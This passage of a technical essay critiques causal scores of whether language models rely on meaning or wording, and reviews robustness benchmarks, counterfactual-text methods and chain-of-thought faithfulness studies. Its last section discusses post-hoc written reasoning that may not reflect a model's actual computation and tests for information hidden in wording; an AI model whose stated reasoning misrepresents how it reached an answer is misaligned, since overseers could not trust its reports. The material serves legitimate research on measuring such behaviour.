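R² is the share of the variation in ADCE that the line accounts for. A model that answered every question correctly would be given four edited versions of each, or two for unscrambling, so the number of edited questions is at most 5,276 for GSM8k and 280 for entailment.

The fits are close, and within each family the larger models had higher accuracy and higher ADCE. Han and colleagues conclude that more accurate models depend more on deep structure. They also interpret the slope as the extra comprehension needed for each gain in accuracy, so they take a steep slope to indicate a complex task.

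The steepest slope may have a simpler explanation in how the score is calculated. Entailment has two possible answers, so its ADCE is the sum of two accuracies minus 1. If a model has the same accuracy, a, on original and edited questions, its ADCE is 2a − 1 and the slope is 2. In masked tasks, ADCE is close to the accuracy on reworded questions, so the slope is 1 under the same assumption. A two-answer task would therefore have a steeper line than a masked one even if both were equally complex.

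Selecting only questions the model has already solved flattens the line. A weak model that solves 20% of the multiplication questions may solve well over 20% of the reworded versions of those it solved. This raises the line at low accuracies, which may be why the multiplication line predicts an ADCE of 0.43 for a model with an accuracy of zero.

A separate experiment with misspelled multiplication questions illustrates this. As Han and colleagues added more typing errors, the accuracy of Llama-3-8b fell from 0.710 to 0.031 and its ADCE fell from 0.733 to 0.444. A straight line fitted to the five published points has a slope of about 0.46 and an intercept of 0.43, close to the line for the twelve models. On this task, ADCE follows accuracy in much the same way whether the model is weak or the text is damaged. Much of the strong correlation between ADCE and accuracy arises because they measure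 related things.

### Comparing the influence of meaning and wording

Han and colleagues found that the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher for meaning (ADCE) than for wording (AICE). The open-weight models, especially Llama-2, were more sensitive to wording, but less so as they got larger. Han and colleagues conclude that the closed models they tested are not "surface structure learners".

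The gap between the two scores is p1 − 2p0, where p1 and p0 are again the rates of changed answers after edits to the meaning and to the wording. If p1 is close to 1, the gap is positive whenever the model gets more than half of the reworded questions right. ADCE and AICE then add up to about 1. In the misspelling experiment, the sums in every row lie between 0.994 and 1.000. The chart of the two scores therefore mostly shows one number, the error rate on reworded questions. The error in ADCE also counts twice in the gap, usually in favor of meaning.

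The division into open and closed models also explains little about why they differ, because the closed models in this sample were among the most capable. Llama-3-8b, a small open model, had a much higher ADCE than AICE on multiplication, so it would count as relying on meaning there. Comparing open and closed models with the same accuracy would be more informative.

### Different questions for different models

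Because Han and colleagues score each model only on the questions it answers correctly, a better model can get a lower score. Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. One model solves only the easy ones, and rewording makes it fail 10% of them. Another solves all 1,000, and rewording makes it fail 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If every edit to the meaning changes the answer, the weaker model has an ADCE of 0.9 and the better one 0.8.

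The misspelling experiment shows how much the test set can change. Llama-3-8b answered 710 questions correctly when the text had no errors, but only 31 at the highest error level. Between the two highest levels, its accuracy fell by two-thirds, from 0.093 to 0.031, but ADCE stayed almost the same (0.438 and 0.444) because it counted only the questions the model still answered correctly. One remedy would be to compare models on the questions that all of them answer correctly, although a very weak model would leave few of these.

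Editing only solved questions also means that AICE counts losses but never gains, since a question whose answer goes from wrong to right was never in the set. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) shows that such gains can be common. It edited logic problems without changing the correct label, and overall accuracy barely moved because the answers that went from right to wrong roughly balanced those that went the other way. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this instability, which was worst in small models such as Gemma 1B. AICE would have detected it, but would have made rewording look harmful when on balance it wasn't.

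The procedure also undermines the baseline. Han and colleagues tested a model with the architecture of Llama-3-70b and random weights, which wrote gibberish, and report an accuracy and an ADCE of zero. They use this result to check their method, since a model with no understanding should score zero. But the model answered nothing correctly, so there were no questions to edit. Its ADCE is zero divided by zero, and reporting it as zero does not test the method. A useful baseline would get some answers right without understanding them. For example, if a program guessed at random between two labels, about half of its answers would change after either kind of edit, and its ADCE should be near zero.

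The claim that ADCE withstands wrong labels remains unsupported too, because the table for it duplicates the one for misspelled questions.

### Seventy entailment questions

Llama-3-8b had a negative ADCE on entailment, −0.071, which, taken at face value, means that its answers changed more often after edits that kept the meaning than after edits that altered it. Han and colleagues suspected that the model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, and trained it further on the task. They used 42 of the 70 questions for training and 28 for testing. Each question had two pairs of edited versions, so there were 210 training items and 140 test items. After training, ADCE was 0.318.

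A score of −0.071 corresponds to a difference of 2 answers in 28 pairs, or 4 in 56. The test set contains at most 56 pairs, and only about 28 remain if the model first answered about half of the 28 questions correctly. With 28 independent pairs and both rates near one half, the standard error is √(0.25/28 + 0.25/28) = 0.13, so the 95% interval is about −0.33 to 0.19. With all 56 pairs, the interval would be about −0.26 to 0.11. The two pairs made from the same question are probably not independent, which would widen both intervals.

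The negative sign may therefore be due to chance. A true value of zero or slightly above fits the data just as well, so the sign is weaker evidence against monotonicity, the assumption that changing the meaning never prevents an answer from changing.

The improvement is easier to defend. The score of 0.318 matches 14 answers in 44 pairs. With 28 pairs before training and 44 after, the increase of 0.389 has an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. Something probably improved, but the size of the improvement is almost unknown. Han and colleagues also tried other methods, including one that involved no training at all:

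| Llama-3-8b on entailment | Accuracy | ADCE | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.457 | −0.071 | −0.086 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.743 | 0.318 | 0.486 |
| Fine-tuning with an instruction | 0.800 | 0.478 | 0.600 |
| Fine-tuning with an instruction and two examples | 0.786 | 0.533 | 0.572 |
| Instruction and two examples, no training | 0.771 | 0.455 | 0.542 |

The last row supports their idea that the model already had the knowledge. Two solved examples in the prompt can't teach it that a grandfather has descendants, but they can show it what the task is and how to answer. Without the examples, the model's accuracy was about chance, so it may not have understood the task, which is a less interesting failure than being unable to process meaning. The training items were also edited by the same procedure as the test items, so part of the gain from fine-tuning could come from the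 model getting used to how Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrites sentences.

The last column is the ADCE expected if the model were equally accurate on original and edited questions. It follows the measured values fairly closely, considering how few pairs there are. For this task, one could have guessed most of the ADCE results from the accuracies.

### A planted shortcut

The experiment on toxic comments is the most informative test of ADCE on real models, because Han and colleagues built a shortcut into the training data and so knew what a model might rely on instead of meaning. They used CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. The majority group consisted of clearly toxic comments that mention a social identity and clearly harmless comments that don't. The minority group consisted of toxic comments that mention no identity and harmless ones that do. Han and colleagues trained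 Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b on 4,526 comments, of which the majority group made up 50%, 70%, 90% or 100%, and tested them on 200 comments from each group.

For both models, accuracy on majority comments stayed high as the majority share grew, while ADCE fell. On minority comments, accuracy and ADCE followed the same trend.

These results show that ADCE can detect a shortcut that accuracy on the majority group misses, but accuracy on the minority group also reveals it, so they don't establish that a causal score is needed. ADCE is most useful when there is no minority group to test on, perhaps because nobody has thought of the shortcut yet, but it is still possible to write edits that change the meaning and leave everything else in place.

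Majority comments also had to have toxicity ratings above 0.8 or below 0.2, while minority comments only had to be above or below 0.5. Raising the majority share therefore both strengthened the shortcut and removed borderline comments from training. Edited comments are often borderline, because they keep most of the words of a toxic comment but lose the insult. Part of the fall in ADCE could therefore come from training on fewer such cases. Repeating the experiment with the same range of ratings in both groups would separate the two explanations.

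### Rewording on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report accuracies and rates of changed answers, so their results can't be compared directly with ADCE. But they test newer models, and their results match Han and colleagues' finding that stronger models cope better with rewording, at least in school mathematics. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) revisited 100 GSM8k problems on which earlier work had found that reordering the premises lowered accuracy by more than 30% and adding a single clause lowered it by up to 65%. In the new study, format changes and paraphrases had little effect on the stronger models. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant material, so closed models aren't always stable.

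Some of the earlier failures may also have been smaller than they looked. The 100 problems are the basis of GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned each problem into 50 variants with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy dropped consistently, and took this as a sign that the models don't really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with an analysis that gives each original problem its own level of difficulty, because variants of the same problem are not independent. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.

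Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the variants were larger on average than those in the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so each extra digit adds about 1. When they controlled for this, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 remaining models. Names belong to the surface structure and numbers to the deep structure. GSM-Symbolic changes both together, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the model had relied on familiar wording or that the arithmetic had become harder. Five of the 8 models also showed no significant drop under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution.

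The strongest models are still sensitive to wording, though. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine frontier models on reworded mathematical questions based on theorems that a proof-checking program had verified. When a paraphrase changed the order of a comparison, Claude Sonnet answered one version correctly and the other incorrectly 16.7% of the time. Two frontier models had opposite weaknesses on the same theorems, so a single score for sensitivity to wording wouldn't show which rewordings affect which model.

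In all such tests, a supposed paraphrase may not preserve the meaning. *FormInv* also addresses this problem, by comparing the answers of several models to find paraphrases that are probably mislabeled. When applied to MathCheck, an existing benchmark, this audit changed the ranking of the models.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used clinicians for this check. It rewrote medical cases in a different tone or style, asked the clinicians what they would recommend, and compared the models only on cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. Even on these cases, colorful language lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen model from 78.5% to 67.1% in one task, and an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's from 96.0% to 86.6% in another.

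The study concludes that the models respond to how a case is written, not to any real change in its content. Its evidence is stronger than a model's self-check, but it has the same gap as Han and colleagues' entailment items, because a text's meaning can change while its correct answer stays the same. For example, a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom gives the doctor slightly different information, even if most doctors would still recommend the same thing.

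Rewording may also affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites work by Lunardi and colleagues, who paraphrased the questions in existing benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

### Edits that change the correct answer

Newer studies are less reassuring about edits to the meaning, particularly when the edited question resembles a famous one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models well-known probability puzzles and disguised versions with the same mathematical structure. The models solved nearly all the familiar puzzles, apart from Simpson's paradox, but did over 20% worse on average on the disguised ones. The study also included a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant should not switch doors, unlike in the original. It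 warns that a model relying on the resemblance may still give the famous answer.

Disguising a puzzle changes its surface structure but not its deep structure, so the answer should stay the same. The answer should change when Monty Hall is reversed, because the deep structure is different even though much of the surface structure remains. A model that recalls famous puzzles by their wording can fail both tests. Masking a number would not reveal this reliance on wording, because the model is unlikely to repeat a stored answer when the question can't be answered.

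*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies the same idea to competition mathematics. Its simple edits change a problem but leave the original solution method intact, while its hard edits change few words but make that method fail. A model that has learned which method goes with which kind of problem can solve the simple version without having learned why the method works. ADCE doesn't measure whether a new answer is correct, so a model that used the old method on a hard edit and got a new but wrong number would receive full credit.

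*DeltaLogic* (2026) turns existing logic questions into short episodes in which one premise changes. *DeltaLogic* finds that small models, including some with about 4 billion parameters, can reason well from fixed premises and still fail to update their conclusions after such an edit. High static accuracy in these models did not guarantee sensitivity to meaning, whereas ADCE and accuracy rose together in the experiments of Han and colleagues.

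The clearest example of the two coming apart is in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), which followed a model through its training. The task was to decide which of two conclusions can be reached by following a chain of premises. The study edited one premise in each of 345 problems in two ways, so that the correct answer either stayed the same or switched to the alternative. A search algorithm verified the answers, so no language model had to judge them. Accuracy changed as follows over the passes through the training data:

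| | Pass 15 | Pass 16 | Pass 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay the same | 79.4% | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Answer should switch | 62.6% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Sum of both, minus 100% | 42.0% | 29.9% | 17.7% |

The middle row shows that the model increasingly ignored the edit. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* notes that ignoring the edit is enough to be correct in the top row, so that row alone makes the model look more and more robust. The bottom row, which falls throughout, combines the two accuracies as ADCE does in tasks with two answers, except that it includes problems the model first got wrong. These results are a good reason to test both kinds of edit on the same items, as Han and colleagues do. They are also evidence that further training doesn't always make a model more responsive to meaning.

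Meaning and wording are also hard to separate when researchers look inside a model instead of at its answers. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared how three kinds of edits shift a model's internal values: edits that changed the meaning, rewrites that kept it, and superficial edits matched to the first kind. In the late layers, changing the meaning had more effect than the matched superficial edits, which on its own would suggest that the internal values reflect meaning. But the rewrites that kept the meaning also had a large effect, sometimes larger than the edits that changed it. The study concludes that its comparison doesn't isolate meaning from surface form, because the edits mix changes of content with changes of wording.

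## Checks where the counterfactual is known

When the data don't identify a causal effect, researchers can't check an estimate of it directly. They therefore test their methods on cases where they know the true effect from another source. Success on such a case is informative only if the case contains the difficulty that the method faces in real use. For ADCE, the approximated direct effect of meaning, the difficulty is that the two kinds of edit result in different wordings.

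### A simulation without text

In an appendix, Han and colleagues test ADCE and AICE (the rate of changed answers after wording-only edits) on simulated data. A single number stands for each of the question x, its meaning d and its wording s:

d = x + ε_d
s = x + ε_s
y = 1 if σ(c1·d + c2·s + ε_y) > 0.5, otherwise y = 0

Here x and ε_y come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε_d and ε_s from one with variance 0.25. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive. So y is 1 when the weighted sum of meaning, wording and noise is positive, and the weights c1 and c2 determine how much each matters.

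Han and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which predicts y from a weighted sum of d and s, on 100,000 examples. They defined the true effect of meaning as the average change in the model's output when d alone increases by one unit, and defined the true effect of wording the same way for s. If d has all the weight and c1 = 1, increasing d by one unit raises the chance that y = 1 from 50% to about 75%. This is consistent with the true effects they report, which range from 0 to 0.25.

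They then computed the approximations on 10,000 new cases. The edit to meaning set d to 0 and added a small random disturbance to s, while the wording-only edit added the same disturbance but left d unchanged. As c1 increased, the true effect of meaning rose and that of wording fell, and ADCE and AICE followed the same trends. But the approximated and true curves matched closely only after Han and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They justified the rescaling by noting that ADCE can range from −1 to 1, whereas the true effects stay between 0 and 0.25.

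Rescaling removes information about the size of the effects. An ADCE that rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and one that rises from 0 to 0.80 both become curves from 0 to 1, so any two rising curves meet at both ends. The match therefore supports using ADCE to rank models by their reliance on meaning, but it gives little support to the claim that a particular model relies more on meaning than on wording, because that claim depends on the sizes of ADCE and AICE.

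The simulation also avoids the main problem with text, the error that real experiments introduce by replacing one wording with another. Because d and s are separate numbers, a researcher can change either one and keep the other. Han and colleagues put the same disturbed s into both edits, which is like asking for 50 times 20 in the wording "What is MASK times 20?". In this setting, ADCE is exactly the total direct effect, measured in changed answers.

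The same equations could test that step. Suppose meaning and wording have equal weights and the model has learned to answer 1 whenever d + s is positive. The share of answers that an edit changes is then arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the model's weighted sum before and after the edit. This gives the following rates for a small disturbance of the wording (variance 0.25) and a large one (variance 1):

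| | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | 0.074 | 0.140 |
| Meaning removed (d = 0) | 0.167 | 0.250 |

With the small disturbance in both edits, as in the appendix, ADCE is 0.167 − 0.074 = 0.093, which is correct. If removing the meaning also disturbs the wording more, ADCE becomes 0.250 − 0.074 = 0.176, but the true direct effect is 0.250 − 0.140 = 0.110, so ADCE is 60% too high. Nobody can observe the 0.140 with real questions, so a simulation like this would be useful for finding out how large the error can get.

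### Reviews rewritten by people

Another way to obtain a known effect is to have people write the counterfactual text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. In their simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that it had achieved its goal.

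Since both versions of a review exist, anyone can run a model on both and subtract:

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

N is the model's list of probabilities for one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues used these differences to grade explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept such as food quality affects a model's output. The methods have no access to the edited review. Each method's error is the average distance between the estimated and observed differences, measured in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two differences, norm difference compares only their size, and L2 distance reflects both.

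These are the errors for BERT, a language model from Google that Abraham and colleagues had trained further to predict the star rating (lower is better):

| Method | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching with another review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner, a regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP, which erases an aspect from the model's internal values | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
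| TCAV, which measures sensitivity along an internal direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among the aspects | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Matching was meant as a simple baseline. To estimate what bad food would do to the lobster review, it picks a different diner's review that has bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise, and compares the model's outputs on the two. Most of the more sophisticated methods did worse, and some did worse than random guessing on at least one measure. Abraham and colleagues note that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because matching and S-Learner use both the specific change being estimated and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP use neither.

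*CEBaB* also distinguishes a concept's effect on the model from its effect on human readers. Changing the food in a review from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, but the effect of service was about 45% larger on BERT than on readers. An explanation of BERT should report the effect on BERT, 1.42, even where the readers' ratings better reflect the quality of the restaurant.

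The reference values contain noise too. In 176 cases, two edits had the same original review and the same goal. Readers' majority ratings of the two edited versions usually differed by at most one star, which Abraham and colleagues consider minor. But turning a noisy restaurant into a pleasantly quiet one changed the rating by only 0.72 stars on average, so a one-star difference can exceed the effect being measured. Averaging over many reviews reduces this problem, but the error measure compares effects one review at a time, so even a perfect method would probably not reach an error of zero.

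### Texts generated from a causal model

A crowdworker who edits a restaurant review is guessing what the diner would have written after a worse meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this guess in *LIBERTy* by inventing the process that produces the texts. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. For each, they wrote a structural causal model with at least eight concepts. In the job data, for example, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, which influence whether the applicant counts as weak, qualified or outstanding.

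OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text of 300 to 350 words on average. It also receives a persona (a few facts about the writer) and a template taken from real writing, which make the texts more varied. To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues follow three steps described by Pearl:

1. Keep the noise terms, persona and template of the original.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
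3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again.

GPT-4o always picks the most probable token, so sampling adds no noise. The second text is therefore the true counterfactual by construction, at least for this invented process. Toker and colleagues call their reference values "silver" instead of "gold" because the process and the texts are synthetic. They argue that synthetic data is acceptable for grading explanations, which only have to describe how a model responds to its input, not how real hiring works.

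The study tested eight methods on five models. The best one matched texts using the internal values of a smaller model trained on the task. Its average error was 0.34, and it put the effects of two concept changes in the right order 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual gave an average error of 0.55 and the right order 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Gat and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on *CEBaB*, where counterfactuals written by a language model beat matching.

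Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in what the benchmarks use as ground truth. The *CEBaB* references are small edits by people, which language models are good at imitating, while *LIBERTy* requires a method to reproduce the effects of the underlying process. But *LIBERTy* may have a bias of its own, because the matched texts, unlike rewritten ones, come from the same generator as the reference texts. Either way, the result matters for Han and colleagues' ADCE, which describes how models respond to questions rephrased by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Edits from another source could give a different value, or even a different ranking of models.

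The two benchmarks also measure different effects. *CEBaB* holds the other aspects fixed, so it measures a direct effect of food or service. *LIBERTy* lets changes spread to other concepts, so it measures a total effect. Changing an applicant's gender, for example, may also change the education described in the statement, so a model that did not use gender would still change its verdict in some of these cases. Researchers could use the causal graphs to separate direct and indirect effects, but the published scores for sensitivity to a concept combine them.

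The results for GPT-4o, the only proprietary model among the five, complicate one of the paper's main claims, that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o's predictions moved by 0.594 when gender changed and by 0.300 when age changed, compared with true effects of 1.271 and 1.154. For race, however, they moved by 0.724, more than the true effect of 0.484 and more than any other model's predictions. GPT-4o was also never trained on the invented data, so it may have responded weakly to gender and age simply because it hadn't learned the rules linking them to violence.

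A generator like this could also supply what the question experiments lack. If the concept values count as the deep structure and the template as the surface structure, GPT-4o can write all four combinations of old or new meaning with old or new template. Positivity would then hold, and researchers could compare ADCE with the true direct effect on real text. Toker and colleagues keep the template the same within each pair, so their results don't include this comparison. The comparison would also treat the template as all of the wording and count any other change in GPT-4o's phrasing as a change in meaning.

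### Replaying the random draws

Toker and colleagues ruled out ordinary sampling because it adds noise that they couldn't hold fixed. A researcher who controls the sampler can hold the noise fixed by replaying it, as described earlier for the Gumbel-max trick. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this method with a story about a sea captain named Lyra, and ask how the story would have continued if the model had named her Maeve. The model can't answer this question because it doesn't store the random draws behind its earlier choices. A program that stored them can change the name and regenerate the rest of the story with the same noise.

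A three-word vocabulary is enough to show when a replayed answer can change. Suppose a model is about to answer "1000", "100" or "10", and an intervention inside the network changes their probabilities. Each answer's total is again the logarithm of its probability plus a Gumbel draw, and the model gives the answer with the largest total.

| Word | Random draw | Probability before | Total before | Probability after | Total after |
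|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.05 | −1.80 |

The model answers "1000" both times. With these probabilities, it would do so for any draws that made it answer "1000" the first time. Write p for the probabilities before the intervention and q for those after it. The answer can switch from word i to word j only if

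q_j / q_i > p_j / p_i

For "100" against "1000", the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.58, so the answer can't switch to "100", although "100" has become more probable.

If nobody stored the draws, Ravfogel and colleagues infer draws that could have produced the observed text. In the example, the total for "1000" must have been the largest. One can sample this winning total from a standard Gumbel distribution and the other two from their own Gumbel distributions, cut off at the winning value. Subtracting each word's log probability from its total then gives the noise. Many sets of draws fit the same observed word, so the procedure gives a distribution of counterfactual texts instead of a single one.

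The inference assumes that the text came from a Gumbel sampler. Another common design draws one random number between 0 and 1 and gives each word an interval as long as its probability. If the order is "100", "1000", "10", the interval for "1000" runs from 0.30 to 0.80 before the intervention and from 0.35 to 0.95 after it. A draw of 0.32 then gives "1000" before and "100" after. This switch happens in 10% of the runs that first gave "1000", while the Gumbel sampler never switches. If the list begins with "1000", the interval sampler never switches either. The counterfactual can therefore depend on the order of the vocabulary list. A sampler that used unrelated noise before and after the intervention would switch 40% of the time.

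Because all these samplers have the same output probabilities, their outputs can't show which of them correctly models the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution if the sampler adds independent noise to each word's score, picks the word with the largest total and reproduces the model's probabilities. They assume this design because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice, going back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, but neither reason shows that a particular program uses it. Anyone with access to the program can read its code or install a Gumbel sampler before generating the text, and then the counterfactual is known. If the sampler is unknown, the counterfactual depends on an assumption about the noise.

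Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of interventions on GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8b. The interventions included shifting a model's internal values along a direction associated with gender, editing a stored fact, and training a model to follow instructions. If an intervention affects only gender, a sentence unrelated to gender should come out the same when the noise is replayed, but such sentences often changed.

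The amount of changed text can still exaggerate a side effect. Each word the model generates depends on the earlier ones, so one different word can alter everything after it. The sampler also assigns its noise by position. If the counterfactual text has one extra word, every later word gets the noise originally used for the following word, and the rest of the sentence may change even if the intervention didn't affect it. Comparing the probabilities at each position of the original text, with and without the intervention, would show where the intervention has a direct effect and where the change only follows from an earlier word.

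A counterfactual that closely resembles the original is not necessarily correct. *Gumbel Machine* uses recovered noise as an adjustable control, so the user can choose how similar the new text is to a reference text. A researcher who wants to know what a model would have written cannot choose the similarity, because the sampler and its random draws determine the answer.

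## Experiments that edit the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It comes between the question and the answer, so it can be treated as a mediator:

question → written reasoning → answer
question → answer

The indirect effect is the part of the question's influence on the answer that passes through the written steps. The direct effect is the part that bypasses them, which is possible because the question is still in the model's input when it generates the answer. Both effects measure the influence of the whole question, including its deep and surface structure, so neither separates the influence of meaning from that of wording.

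### Swapping the reasoning of two questions

Here the mediator is the written reasoning, which is separate from the question, and the network will continue from any text, whoever wrote it. A researcher can therefore paste the reasoning produced for one question after another question and record the answer. This produces the cross-world counterfactual, which masked questions could not produce because nobody can ask for 50 times 20 while hiding the 50.

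Suppose a model reasons about "What is 50 times 20?" by writing "50 times 2 is 100, and ten times that is 1000". For "What is 30 times 20?", it writes "30 times 2 is 60, and ten times that is 600". To measure the pure indirect effect, we keep the first question and give the model the second piece of reasoning. To measure the pure direct effect, we ask the second question and keep the first piece of reasoning. Three hypothetical models would respond as follows, with an effect of 1 if the answer is no longer 1000:

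| Model | 50 × 20 with the reasoning for 30 × 20 | 30 × 20 with the reasoning for 50 × 20 | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last number | 600 | 1000 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the written steps | 1000 | 600 | 0 | 1 |
| Declines to answer if the two don't match | none | none | 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 1 for all three models, because each answers 600 when both the question and the reasoning change. For the third model, the two pure effects add up to 2.

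The first model doesn't have to follow the argument, since the pasted text already contains the result. A finer test changes an early step to "50 times 2 is 120" and lets the model write the rest. If the model builds on that step, it will reach 1200. If it still answers 1000, it may have ignored the step or noticed and corrected the error, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

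Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. They summarized each test as an area over a curve, roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where they cut or corrupted the text.

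| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which is text the model produces after its conclusion is settled. For ARC Easy, though, the low value follows almost entirely from the accuracies. If the model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, at least 92% of its answers must be the same in both cases. Reasoning can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

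Two further tests checked whether reasoning helps for reasons other than the content of its steps. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit probably doesn't come from information hidden in the choice of words.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums. A model that can do a sum without written reasoning has little need to depend on it. The prompting method also matters. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupted reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the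 question into subquestions.

### Swaps between questions in twelve models

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, carried out the full swap. GPT-4 altered each question, for example from "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", and the researchers discarded poor alterations by hand. With 0 for the original and 1 for the altered version, and the question written before the reasoning, they computed

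indirect effect = accuracy(0, 0) − accuracy(0, 1)
direct effect = accuracy(0, 0) − accuracy(1, 0)

These are the two pure effects with the sign reversed, measured as a loss of accuracy. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, which wrote their own reasoning, the losses in percentage points were:

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
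| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

In mathematics, ChatGPT mostly followed the pasted steps, while GPT-4 mostly didn't. Paul and colleagues found from GPT-4's outputs that it treated the pasted steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones, so its low indirect effect doesn't mean that it ignored them. They also report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. That figure equals the average of its three indirect effects, so it is probably a net loss of accuracy, in which answers that became right cancel out some that became wrong.

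In a larger comparison of twelve models, GPT-4 wrote all the reasoning. Paul and colleagues call these effects "controlled", but a controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one fixed value, and here the reasoning still varies from question to question. ChatGPT was in both comparisons, and its indirect effect on StrategyQA fell from 15.3 with its own reasoning to 2.6 with GPT-4's. On GSM8K it barely changed, from 56.3 to 57.8.

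The paper contradicts itself about model size, saying both that the indirect effect improves from 7 to 70 billion parameters and that it worsens as models become more capable. The indirect effect on GSM8K rose from 27.5 for Llama-2-7B to 57.2 for Llama-3-70B, but these models differ in generation as well as size. A model also can't lose more accuracy than it had, which limits the measured effect for weak models. This limit may partly explain why Llama-3-70B's indirect effect fell from 66.9 on problems with two reasoning steps to 37.5 on problems with six.

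Paul and colleagues also trained small models to depend more on their written reasoning. Part of the training rewarded a model for giving the altered answer when it received the altered reasoning. On StrategyQA, the indirect effect was 39.9 after this training, compared with 32.2 after ordinary training on reasoning. Because the training rewards the behavior that the test measures, the increase shows that models can be trained to depend on the text, but not that the text describes their computation more accurately.

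### Four possible causal structures

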